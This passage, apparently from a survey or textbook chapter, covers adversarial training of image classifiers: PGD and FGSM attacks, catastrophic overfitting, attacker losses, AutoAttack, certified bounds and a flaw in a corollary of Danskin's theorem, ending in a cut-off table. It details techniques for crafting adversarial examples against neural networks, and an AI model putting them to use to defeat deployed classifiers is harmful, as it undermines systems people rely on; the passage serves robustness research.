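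Their tests gave the conjecture some support. They attacked the trained networks with a loss from Carlini and Wagner, which measures how far the highest-scoring wrong label leads the correct one. Accuracy under this attack was 94.0% on MNIST and 46.8% on CIFAR-10, so the attack was slightly weaker than PGD on cross-entropy. But a few failed attacks can't rule out a better one, and an attack with a different loss or step rule is still first-order.

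### The 2017 networks and the role of capacity

The MNIST network had two convolutional layers and one large fully connected layer. Mądry and colleagues trained it with 40 PGD steps of size 0.01, which gave the 98.8% clean accuracy and 89.3% worst robust accuracy reported earlier. With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 99.2% clean accuracy but only 6.4% accuracy under FGSM.

The trained network's first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters set every pixel below some threshold to zero, so small changes to dark pixels had no effect. But when such features were built in by hand, a simple PGD attack fooled the resulting networks on every test image.

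The CIFAR-10 experiments used a budget of 8 brightness levels and trained with seven attack steps of 2 levels each. They compared a standard residual network with a version ten times as wide.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary training | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard, PGD training | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
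| Wide, ordinary training | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, PGD training | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) measured 93.3% clean accuracy and 70.7% robust accuracy at the same budget on a much larger network from 2023.

Capacity, roughly the range of functions that a network can represent, matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. A straight line may separate two sets of points but cut through the boxes of radius ε around them, so separating the boxes requires a more complicated boundary. In the table, PGD training lowers clean accuracy by 13.3 points for the standard network but only 7.9 for the wide one.

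Mądry and colleagues started with an MNIST network of two filters in the first layer and four in the second, and repeatedly doubled its size. The small networks converged to predicting the same digit for every image when trained against PGD, but became accurate classifiers with ordinary training.

This can happen because a network that ignores its input and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.303, whatever the attacker does. If a small network can't separate the digits without a higher average robust loss, ignoring the input is the better solution under the objective. Larger networks avoid this, and the robust loss reached in training fell as capacity grew. Capacity doesn't make up for training on a weak attack, though, since networks trained on FGSM at these budgets had no robustness to PGD.

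### Choosing the step size

PGD can move an input no further than the number of steps times the step size. Ten steps of 0.01 cover at most 0.1, so with a larger perturbation budget PGD may stop well short of the best point. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports a case on tabular security data where PGD with a step size of 0.01 was weaker than FGSM. PGD became steadily stronger as the step size grew, and overtook FGSM at 0.05.

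Large steps have the opposite problem, as the one-dimensional example showed. Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, starts with large steps and shrinks them. As *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it, the attack starts with a step size of 2ε and halves it at a checkpoint if fewer than about 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step size if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the previous checkpoint. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far. APGD also uses momentum, which carries part of the previous move into the next one.

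In the one-dimensional example, if APGD started at 0 without momentum, it would first jump uselessly between distant points with steps of 2 and 1. A step of 0.5 would then take it to 0.5, where the loss is 0.96, and a step of 0.25 would bring it back to 0.25, where the loss is 0.9975.

Recent work adapts the step in other ways. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) replaces the sign function with a separate scale for each coordinate, based on accumulated gradients. The main reported benefit is that the adversarial examples transfer better to other networks, which helps black-box attacks more than the inner maximisation. *SORA* (2026) uses the curvature of the loss to choose step sizes during fast adversarial training. It also discusses checking whether one step is enough by comparing the gradients from the first two PGD steps. If they point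 in nearly the same direction, the loss is close to linear and a single step gives much the same perturbation as several.

### Choosing the attacker's loss

Changing the loss often makes more difference. A network computes a score for each label and then turns the scores into probabilities. Writing zᵢ for the score of label i and pᵢ for its probability, the input gradient of cross-entropy is

the sum over wrong labels i of pᵢ · ∇(zᵢ − z_y)

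Cross-entropy pushes the input towards every wrong label at once, weighting each by its probability. When the network is very confident in the correct label, these probabilities are tiny, and a computer may round them to zero. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, calculate that this happens once the correct label's logit leads by about 16.6 in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 103 in 32-bit arithmetic. The computed gradient is then zero and PGD doesn't move, even if an adversarial example is nearby.

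They rescale the scores before each step to minimise the largest possible rounding error. On one strong CIFAR-10 network, 100 steps of PGD left an accuracy of 67.96% with plain cross-entropy and 65.95% with the rescaled version. AutoAttack, with at least 4,900 steps, left 65.87%. An earlier version with a fixed scale had reached 65.96%, so the new theory improved the attack by only 0.01 percentage points on this network.

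Rounding may not fully explain the gain. With two labels, rescaling the scores leaves the sign of the exact gradient unchanged, so any improvement would have to come from rounding. With ten labels, rescaling also changes how much weight each wrong label gets, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Another popular loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which subtracts the correct label's score from the highest wrong label's score, then divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the correct label scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the DLR loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1), or −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change the loss, so larger scores alone don't weaken the attack.

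Al-Najjar and Jelasity initialise APGD with cross-entropy, then use DLR for the main search. In their best version, the attack also moves away from an unlikely label in its first few steps. This version reduced one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 67.44%, compared with 70.28% for cross-entropy alone and 68.23% for DLR alone. A targeted attack, which tries several wrong labels one at a time, reduced it to 67.29% but took about seven times as long.

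*MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) optimises eight losses together over a small set of perturbations. With five perturbations per image, it fooled 17 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks on 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more images than APGD with cross-entropy. But running APGD separately with each of the eight losses did about as well, so most of the gain seems to come from trying more losses rather than optimising them jointly. Three of the losses were nearly as effective as all eight.

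For most adversarially trained networks, attacking with a better loss lowers measured accuracy by a few points, but the drop can be much larger. Yu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 defence, Neural level sets, that kept 79.12% accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy but only 40.07% with the Carlini–Wagner loss. Both attacks were first-order and took 100 steps, so resisting PGD on cross-entropy doesn't guarantee resistance to other first-order attacks. The result doesn't refute the conjecture about local maxima, which concerns the values of a given loss.

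Better losses don't always close the gap to AutoAttack either. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with MMA, accuracy was 47.05% under the attack with the rescaled loss and 39.76% under AutoAttack. On an MNIST network trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues, rescaling the loss made no real difference (93.07% against 93.06%), while AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 90.85%. AutoAttack takes far more steps and includes an attack that uses no gradients, so we can't tell from these figures whether the 100-step attacks needed more steps or a different kind of search.

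## How the attack used in training limits the robustness gained

An attack returns one perturbation in S, and the loss there can't exceed the maximum over S. A certified bound is a proven upper limit on the loss across the whole of S. So for any model and any example,

loss found by the attack ≤ robust loss ≤ certified bound

Certified accuracy, the share of examples for which a bound rules out misclassification, is at most the true robust accuracy, which is at most the accuracy under an attack. For very small networks, researchers can compute the true robust accuracy exactly. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) did this for an MNIST network trained against PGD. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, its accuracy was 97.66% under PGD and 96.7% by the exact calculation, so PGD failed to find existing adversarial examples for about 1% of the images. At a budget of 0.3, the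 exact calculation was too large to finish.

The gap can be much wider than that. Take a network with one input x and two ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Let its margin be

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.4)

and let the example be x = 0.5 with a budget of 0.3, so the attacker can choose any x from 0.2 to 0.8. The margin rises from 0.2 to 0.4 as x goes from 0.2 to 0.4, and stays at 0.4 from there on. The worst input is x = 0.2, with a logistic loss of 0.598. But the input gradient at 0.5 is zero, so FGSM doesn't move and finds a loss of only 0.513. PGD finds the worst input only if its random start falls below 0.4, which happens one time in three.

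Adversarial training adjusts the model to lower the loss on the inputs that the attack finds. The robust loss is the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. Training can lower the attack's loss by reducing the robust loss or by widening the gap between the two, and which of these happened can't be determined from the training loss alone.

### FGSM training and label leaking

Mądry and colleagues trained their wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM as well as on PGD, with the same budget of 8 brightness levels.

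| | Trained on FGSM | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90.3% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 95.1% | 56.1% |
| Accuracy under PGD, 20 steps | 0.0% | 45.8% |
| Average training loss under its own attack | 0.0056 | 0.0218 |

The FGSM network has the lower training loss of the two, 0.0056, but PGD found an adversarial example for every test image that the network had classified correctly. If 0.0056 were the network's true average robust loss, then by the ln 2 argument at most 0.8% of the training images could have adversarial examples.

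The 95.1% accuracy on FGSM examples is suspicious by itself because it exceeds the clean accuracy, which means the FGSM perturbations were helping the network. A true worst-case perturbation can't raise accuracy, since the attacker can always leave the image unchanged.

FGSM's perturbations can help a network classify an image because the attack uses the correct label to compute the gradient. FGSM moves almost every pixel up or down by exactly the full budget, and the pattern of signs depends on the label. A network can learn to recognise such patterns and infer the label from them. This is called label leaking, and Mądry and colleagues attribute it to the very restricted set of examples that FGSM produces. The problem is less severe at smaller budgets, because the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same perturbations as PGD.

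### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM takes far less computation than PGD, so researchers kept looking for ways to train with it. Wong and colleagues found that a small change was often enough, in which the attack starts from a random point in the ball, takes one step, and clips the result to the budget. They also found that a model trained with FGSM can gain some robustness and then suddenly lose all of it, a failure they named catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD drops to 0% even on the training data, so a difference between training and test images can't be the cause.

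Their CIFAR-10 results, measured at a budget of 8/255 against a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts, depend heavily on the starting point and step size.

| Training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the unchanged image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 8/255 | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
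| FGSM from a random start | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | | 82.46% | 50.69% |

FGSM training with a random start matched the 45.8% of the 2017 network, and Wong and colleagues describe it as equally effective as PGD training. With the same modern training schedule, PGD was still 4.6 points better, but training took 69 minutes on a single graphics card, compared with about 12 for FGSM.

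Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a training run in which robustness to PGD collapsed. For most of the run, FGSM was almost as strong an attack as PGD, with PGD's average loss at most 1.05 times FGSM's. Then, around the 23rd pass through the training data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

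"Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" explains the collapse of FGSM training through gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear in the ball, in which case FGSM finds the exact maximum, and near 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. During the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass through the data. The network had become so strongly curved around each image that a full-size step in the gradient direction no longer produced an effective attack.

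The same thing happened in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, which is small enough to inspect. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies noise, and its weights had grown far larger than the others'. A little noise in the image then switched many ReLU units on, which changed the gradient completely. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't trace the effect to individual filters.

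#### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues suspected that random starts help by making the perturbations more varied, since plain FGSM produces only perturbations at the corners of the ℓ∞ ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting PGD to corners during training. The network reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD, so variety doesn't seem to matter much.

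Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter on average, and the linear approximation is better over short distances. With a step size α, the mean squared change per pixel is

ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

At α = 1.25ε (the 10/255 row of the table), the typical change is about 0.89ε, or 7 brightness levels instead of 8. At α = 2ε (the 16/255 row, where training collapsed), the typical change is the full ε again, because every pixel ends up at one limit or the other.

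If the perturbation's length is what matters, plain FGSM with a step of 7 levels should do as well as FGSM with a random start. With early stopping in all cases, it reached 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% for plain FGSM with the full step.

Shorter perturbations only raise the budget at which training collapses. Plain FGSM training worked up to a budget of 6/255. With a random start, it worked up to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero. Training with two PGD steps also collapsed, but at larger budgets.

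#### Detecting and preventing the collapse

The training loss does not reveal this failure, so detecting it requires a stronger attack. Wong and colleagues run PGD on a small batch of training images during training, and stop when accuracy under this attack suddenly drops. This preserves some robustness but often leaves the network undertrained, as the 71.14% clean accuracy in the table shows.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead add a penalty, GradAlign, equal to one minus the gradient alignment. FGSM training with this penalty didn't collapse even at a budget of 32/255 or in runs of up to 200 passes through the data. Training takes about three times as long as with plain FGSM, because the penalty requires differentiating through the input gradient.

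Their results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, were less clear. Plain FGSM training didn't collapse at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. At 6/255, the random-start version collapsed after three passes and the plain version did not, the opposite of what happened on CIFAR-10. They did not repeat these compute-heavy runs with different random seeds, so the reversal could be due to chance.

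### Recent work on the collapse

Later remedies are mostly variations on the ideas above. *SORA* groups them into methods that add random noise, add penalties, adapt the step size, or choose better starting points, sometimes by reusing perturbations from earlier in training.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a fairly direct warning sign of the collapse. Before it happens, a few training perturbations already lower the loss, although the attack is supposed to raise it. This is the overshoot from the one-dimensional FGSM example, where the full step led to a lower loss than no step. The proposed method penalises these abnormal examples and reportedly prevents the collapse with little extra computation.

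*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a trigger pattern in the training data and the network learns to respond to it. The comparison fits label leaking, since a one-step perturbation can act as a trigger that reveals the label. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely forgotten the features that several classes share, but this doesn't establish why the forgetting begins.

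Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, gives the most detailed timeline of the collapse in robustness. Pan saved a network's weights every 100 batches during FGSM training, along with a running average of past weights. Between two saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights' accuracy under PGD stayed at 44–46% throughout.

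Pan then evaluated networks along the straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the training attack at each point. After the collapse, robustness fell by 69–77% along this line, while the training loss changed by at most 7.5%. A robust network and a broken one can therefore have almost the same training loss, with no loss barrier between them, so gradient descent on that loss is only weakly driven toward the robust one.

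A short warning preceded the loss of robustness, as the cosine between the training perturbation and a PGD perturbation fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. Testing with only a three-step PGD attack would have missed the collapse, because accuracy under that attack rose to 86% while a ten-step attack defeated the network.

To counter collapse, Pan checks accuracy under ten-step PGD after every pass and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy has dropped more than 8 points below its best. The underlying training method also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. It collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none of four with it. The runs with the reset averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as the 50.49% from PGD training with averaged weights, and took about half the training time.

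Pan points out that zero collapses in four runs is statistically compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The method is also sensitive to the threshold. With 10 points instead of 8, the reset in one run came a pass too late and the network finished at 7.94%. The method also doesn't work for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts along with the weights.

### Training for one norm and testing on another

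Training with even a perfect attack would protect only against the perturbations in S. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) measured how far robustness carries over between three such sets on CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞ ball limits the change to each input value to 0.03, the ℓ2 ball limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 0.5, and the ℓ1 ball limits the sum of the absolute changes to 12.

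None of these balls contains another. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing each by 0.03 gives a Euclidean length of 1.66 and a sum of 92, far beyond the ℓ2 limit of 0.5 and the ℓ1 limit of 12. But the ℓ2 attacker can change a single value by 0.5, and the ℓ1 attacker can change twelve values from 0 to 1, both far beyond the ℓ∞ limit of 0.03.

The first three rows of the table show networks trained with PGD on one norm, and the last three show networks trained on all the norms. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if every attack in every norm fails on it.

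| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Worst of the three (MAX) | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| All three together (AVG) | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent (MSD) | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

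The network trained on ℓ∞ attacks does almost as well against ℓ2 attacks as the network trained on ℓ2, but loses most of its accuracy to sparse ℓ1 changes. On MNIST, however, the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy falls from 90.3% against ℓ∞ attacks to 13.6% against ℓ2 and 4.2% against ℓ1.

To train for the union, MAX and AVG both run a separate PGD attack for each norm. MAX trains on the perturbation with the largest loss, while AVG trains on all three. MSD combines the norms in a single attack. At each step, it tries one move for each norm, projects each result onto that norm's ball, and continues from the result with the highest loss.

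If every PGD attack found its exact maximum, MAX would find the exact maximum over the union, and MSD could not improve on it. MSD's 12-point lead over MAX therefore comes from the attacks being approximate. On MNIST the lead is larger, with MSD at 58.4% and MAX at 42.1%. However, training with MSD gives slightly less robustness to ℓ∞ attacks than training only on those attacks.

### Why testing needs other attacks

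Gradient masking explains the ℓ1 network's surprisingly low 7.9% in its own norm. A model's gradients are masked when its input gradients don't lead to its adversarial examples, although these exist. This network withstood the ℓ1 PGD attack reasonably well but failed against attacks that use only the predicted label.

Maini and colleagues saw the same problem in their search for good MNIST training settings. Nearly all the networks kept more than 50% accuracy against gradient-based attacks, and most of the drop in accuracy came from one attack that doesn't use gradients. The 2017 MNIST network has this weakness as well. PGD found almost no ℓ2 adversarial examples for it, even with perturbations of length 4.5, which can change which digit a person sees. The network was much more brittle against an attack that uses only predicted labels. Mądry and colleagues suspect that the cause is the network's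 thresholding filters, which block the gradient for pixels below the threshold.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is the usual response to this problem. It runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if all of them fail:

- APGD with cross-entropy, which adapts its own step size.
- Targeted APGD, which tries several wrong labels one at a time with a version of the DLR loss.
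- Targeted FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary to another label.
- Square Attack, which changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses the network's scores but no gradients.

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so a defender can't weaken the test by choosing bad settings. On Pan's networks, adding FAB and Square to the two APGD attacks changed accuracy by at most 0.02 points, which is some evidence against masked gradients. But AutoAttack's result is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and a defence with an unusual design may need an attack written specifically for it.

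In Pan's results, which are all on small networks, plain FGSM training reaches 37.28% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, plain PGD training reaches 44.33%, and PGD training with averaged weights reaches 50.49%. Averaging the weights adds about six points without changing the attack, so the attack used in training is not the only limit on robustness.

Much larger networks and more data improve robustness further. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a very large convolutional network and additional synthetic images to reach about 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about three points above the previous best. Another of their setups narrowly beat the earlier record with 20% less training computation. They extrapolate that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much computation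 goes into training. They estimate a similar limit for people, because some perturbations of this size change what the picture shows. Pan warns more generally that evaluations can favour a method if information about the test images has leaked into its training choices.

On ImageNet, the usual perturbation budget is 4/255. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report 71% accuracy under AutoAttack at this budget, 11.4 points above the earlier record. They trained a vision transformer with about a billion parameters on DataComp-1B, a set of more than a billion web images.

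### Certified training

Certified training minimises the right-hand side of the inequality. If a model's certified bound on an example is below ln 2, no perturbation in S can make the model misclassify it, and training can't achieve this merely by making attacks less effective at finding harmful perturbations. The simplest method is interval bound propagation. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that it can train fairly large networks.

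The method computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit, layer by layer:

1. Start with the interval from xⱼ − ε to xⱼ + ε for each input coordinate.
2. For the lower limit of a weighted sum, use the lower limits of inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of inputs with negative weights. Do the reverse for the upper limit.
3. Apply the ReLU to both limits, which is valid because its output never falls as its input rises.
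4. At the output, combine the lowest possible score for the correct label with the highest possible scores for the others, and compute the cross-entropy.

This takes about as much compute as two ordinary forward passes. The result is differentiable with respect to the parameters, so training can proceed as usual, without an attack.

In the two-unit network from the start of this section, the input and the first unit's output both lie between 0.2 and 0.8, and the second unit's output lies between 0 and 0.4. The margin is the first output minus the second, so it is at least 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, which gives a loss bound of 0.798. For this example, the three quantities in the inequality are 0.513 from FGSM, 0.598 for the true robust loss, and 0.798 for the bound. Because the lower bound on the margin is negative, it cannot certify the prediction, even though no allowed perturbation can change it.

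The bound is loose because the calculation treats the two units as independent. It combines the first unit's output at x = 0.2 with the second unit's output at x = 0.8, although x can't have both values at once. Over many layers, such errors can grow very large.

If the second unit has weight −v instead of −1, the lower bound on the margin becomes 0.2 − 0.4v, so training on this bound pushes v towards zero. But the true worst-case margin is 0.2 for every v from 0 to 1.5, so shrinking v within that range adds no robustness, and in a real network it might reduce accuracy. This is why interval training tends to produce heavily constrained networks with low clean accuracy.

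Networks trained with tighter upper bounds on the worst-case loss often end up with lower certified accuracy, even though a tighter bound is no higher than a looser one for any model, so its minimum over all models can't be higher either. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to optimisation difficulties, because some tighter bounds are discontinuous in the weights or depend on them in ways that make gradient steps unreliable.

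A common type of tighter bound encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, with the lower line set by a rule. If the unit's input ranges from −1 to 0.99, the lower line is flat at zero. If a tiny weight change raises the upper end of that range to 1.01, the lower line switches to the one whose output equals its input, and the lower limit at the left end jumps from 0 to −1. Interval bounds have no such jumps. Their looseness also matters less than it first seems, because training favours networks on which interval bounds are fairly accurate.

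More recent methods combine the two sides of the inequality. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) train on a weighted mixture of an attack's loss and the interval bound, then certify the finished network with a slower and more precise verifier. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255, they certified about 63% of test images with a clean accuracy of about 80%. At 8/255, the figures were about 35% and 53%. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% at 8/255, but that is accuracy under an attack on a different and much larger network, so 35% and 74% are not lower and upper bounds on the true robust accuracy of the same network.

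## The outer minimisation and Danskin's theorem

The training loop computes the parameter gradient on perturbed examples as if they were ordinary data. This needs a justification, because the worst perturbation depends on the parameters. When θ changes, the attacker's best reply changes too, and the loop ignores this second effect. For one example, write the robust loss as

φ(θ) = max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

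The outer minimisation has to lower φ, but the loop only computes the gradient of L at a single fixed δ.

For the linear classifier, this shortcut gives the correct gradient. In the earlier example with weights (2, −1), the worst input at a budget of 0.1 is (0.4, 0.3), with a margin of 0.5. With that input held fixed, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the weights is −0.378 × (0.4, 0.3), or (−0.151, −0.113). Differentiating the closed-form robust loss, which includes the worst-case perturbation, gives the same vector. Danskin's theorem, an optimisation result from the 1960s, gives the conditions under which the shortcut works for other models.

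### Danskin's theorem

As Mądry and colleagues state it, the theorem has three conditions:

- S is non-empty and compact.
- For every δ in S, the loss is differentiable in θ.
- The parameter gradient is continuous in θ and δ together.

Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, a lecture course, also requires the loss itself to be continuous, which guarantees that a worst perturbation exists.

Let M(θ) be the set of maximisers, the perturbations that reach the maximum at θ. The theorem gives the directional derivative φ′(θ; d), the rate at which the robust loss changes as θ starts to move in direction d:

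φ′(θ; d) = max over δ in M(θ) of d · ∇L(θ, x + δ, y)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters θ. If there is only one maximiser δ*, then φ is differentiable at θ, and its gradient is the parameter gradient of the loss at δ*. In that case the training loop computes the exact gradient of φ.

The proof bounds the rate of change of φ from above and below. Suppose θ moves a small distance t along d. The attacker could keep using a maximiser from the original θ, so the change in φ is at least the change in the loss at that maximiser. Dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero shows that the rate of change is at least d · ∇L at that maximiser. This holds for every maximiser at the original θ, so the rate is at least the largest of these values.

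For the upper bound, let δₜ be a worst perturbation at the new parameters. Its loss at the old parameters was at most φ(θ), so φ rises by at most the change in the loss at δₜ. By the mean value theorem, this change is t times d · ∇L, evaluated at δₜ and at some point along the step. Because S is compact, the δₜ accumulate around some member of S as t shrinks, and by continuity that member is a maximiser at the original θ. The upper bound, divided by t, therefore also tends to d · ∇L at a maximiser, and can't exceed the largest such value.

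Neither half of the proof uses a derivative with respect to the input, so S doesn't need a notion of direction. It could be a list of ten alternative wordings of a sentence, since a finite set is compact and continuity in δ is automatic. The attacker could try all ten, and the theorem would justify the parameter step that follows. The theorem doesn't help find the worst perturbation when S is too large to search.

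The theorem also gives the slope of the worst-case loss only at the current parameters. After an appreciable step, the worst perturbation may be different, so the attack has to run again. This is consistent with Balcan and colleagues' finding that taking several parameter steps against the same attack lowers robust accuracy.

### The flawed corollary

Mądry and colleagues derive a corollary from the theorem. They claim that for any maximiser at which the parameter gradient g is nonzero, −g is a descent direction for φ, meaning that a small enough step along −g lowers the robust loss.

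Their proof applies the theorem to the direction g itself. The chosen maximiser contributes g · g to the maximum, so

φ′(θ; g) ≥ g · g > 0

This shows that the robust loss φ rises along g. They then conclude that it falls along −g, which doesn't follow. For a differentiable function, reversing the direction reverses the sign of the rate of change. But φ may have a kink where several maximisers tie, and a function can rise in both directions from a kink.

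Applying the theorem to −g gives

φ′(θ; −g) = max over δ in M(θ) of −g · ∇L(θ, x + δ, y)

The chosen maximiser contributes −g · g, which is negative, but another tied perturbation may contribute a positive number, and the directional derivative is the largest of these contributions. So −g is a descent direction exactly when g has a positive inner product with the gradient at every maximiser, which is always true when there is only one.

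Cevher marks the corollary "proven wrong!" and gives a small counterexample. The model has one parameter θ, the loss is θδ, and δ ranges from −1 to 1, so the robust loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every perturbation gives the same loss. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1, and a step in the opposite direction raises |θ|. But θ = 0 is already the minimum, so no step could have lowered the robust loss. This example alone therefore doesn't show whether the corollary can fail before training reaches a minimum.

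Other papers had repeated the claim by then. *Robust Large-Margin Learning in Hyperbolic Space* (2020) cites Danskin's theorem as ensuring a valid descent direction. Maini and colleagues write that the gradient of the robust loss equals the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation, without requiring that perturbation to be unique. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) makes only the weaker claim that the gradient at a worst perturbation is a subgradient of the robust loss. For a convex function, a subgradient is the slope of a flat surface that touches the graph at the current point and lies nowhere above it. A step against a subgradient can increase the function, as it does for |θ| at 0 when the subgradient is nonzero.

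### Two tied perturbations

The corollary can also fail far from a minimum. Suppose θ has two coordinates and two perturbations tie for the worst loss, with parameter gradients

g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.5, 1)

If the attack returns the first perturbation, the training loop moves θ along −g₁ = (−1, 0). The loss at the first perturbation falls at a rate of 1, since −g₁ · g₁ = −1. The loss at the second rises at a rate of 0.5, since −g₁ · g₂ = 0.5. The robust loss is the larger of the two, so it rises at a rate of 0.5.

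If the inner maximisation returns the second perturbation instead, a step along −g₂ lowers the loss at that perturbation at a rate of 1.25 but raises the loss at the first at a rate of 0.5. Both directions that ordinary training might take therefore increase the robust loss, and a smaller learning rate only makes the increase smaller.

A direction that lowers both losses does exist. The convex hull of g₁ and g₂ is the line segment between them, made up of the vectors (1 − s)g₁ + s g₂ with s from 0 to 1. The squared length of such a vector is (1 − 1.5s)² + s², which is smallest at s = 6/13. The shortest vector is therefore

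v = (4/13, 6/13) ≈ (0.31, 0.46)

Its inner product with both g₁ and g₂ is 4/13, so moving along −v lowers both losses at a rate of about 0.31.

This works for any number of tied gradients. If v is the shortest vector in their convex hull, then every gradient in the hull has an inner product with v of at least v · v. If the inner product were smaller for some gradient, moving slightly from v towards that gradient would give a shorter vector. If v is nonzero, a small enough step along −v therefore lowers the loss at every tied perturbation. If v is zero, no direction lowers all of these losses to first order. For |θ| at 0, the hull is the interval from −1 to 1, so v is 0 and the rule correctly leaves θ unchanged.

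### An algorithm based on several maximisers

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk et al., 2023) presents the counterexample to the corollary and proposes a remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). DDi computes many maximisers for each example and uses them to find a direction in which the robust loss falls. This takes a lot of computation. If each maximiser comes from its own PGD run, ten maximisers require ten attacks and ten parameter gradients per example.

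They report that DDi finds better directions than PGD training. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training, and training was more stable. In the published paper's abstract, they claim the faster rise only for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales a unit's values using their average and spread over the current batch, so one example's loss also depends on the other examples. Smooth activations satisfy the differentiability condition, which ReLU units break at their kinks.

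Latorre and colleagues acknowledge that PGD training still performs better on the usual networks, which have both ReLU units and batch normalisation, and that current theory can't explain why. Cevher, a co-author, remarks in his lecture that the lack of descent doesn't seem to matter in practice. The correction to the theorem is right, but it hasn't yet produced a better way to train a standard network.

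*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) later reported a side effect of DDi in language models. Film-review classifiers trained with DDi gave almost every prediction a probability near 100%, even on adversarial examples made by replacing words. The researchers traced this to the algorithm's gradient normalisation step, then tried the same step in other training methods.

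| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under word replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.96% | 20.42% |
| Ordinary, scores scaled up afterwards | 88.96% | 59.29% |
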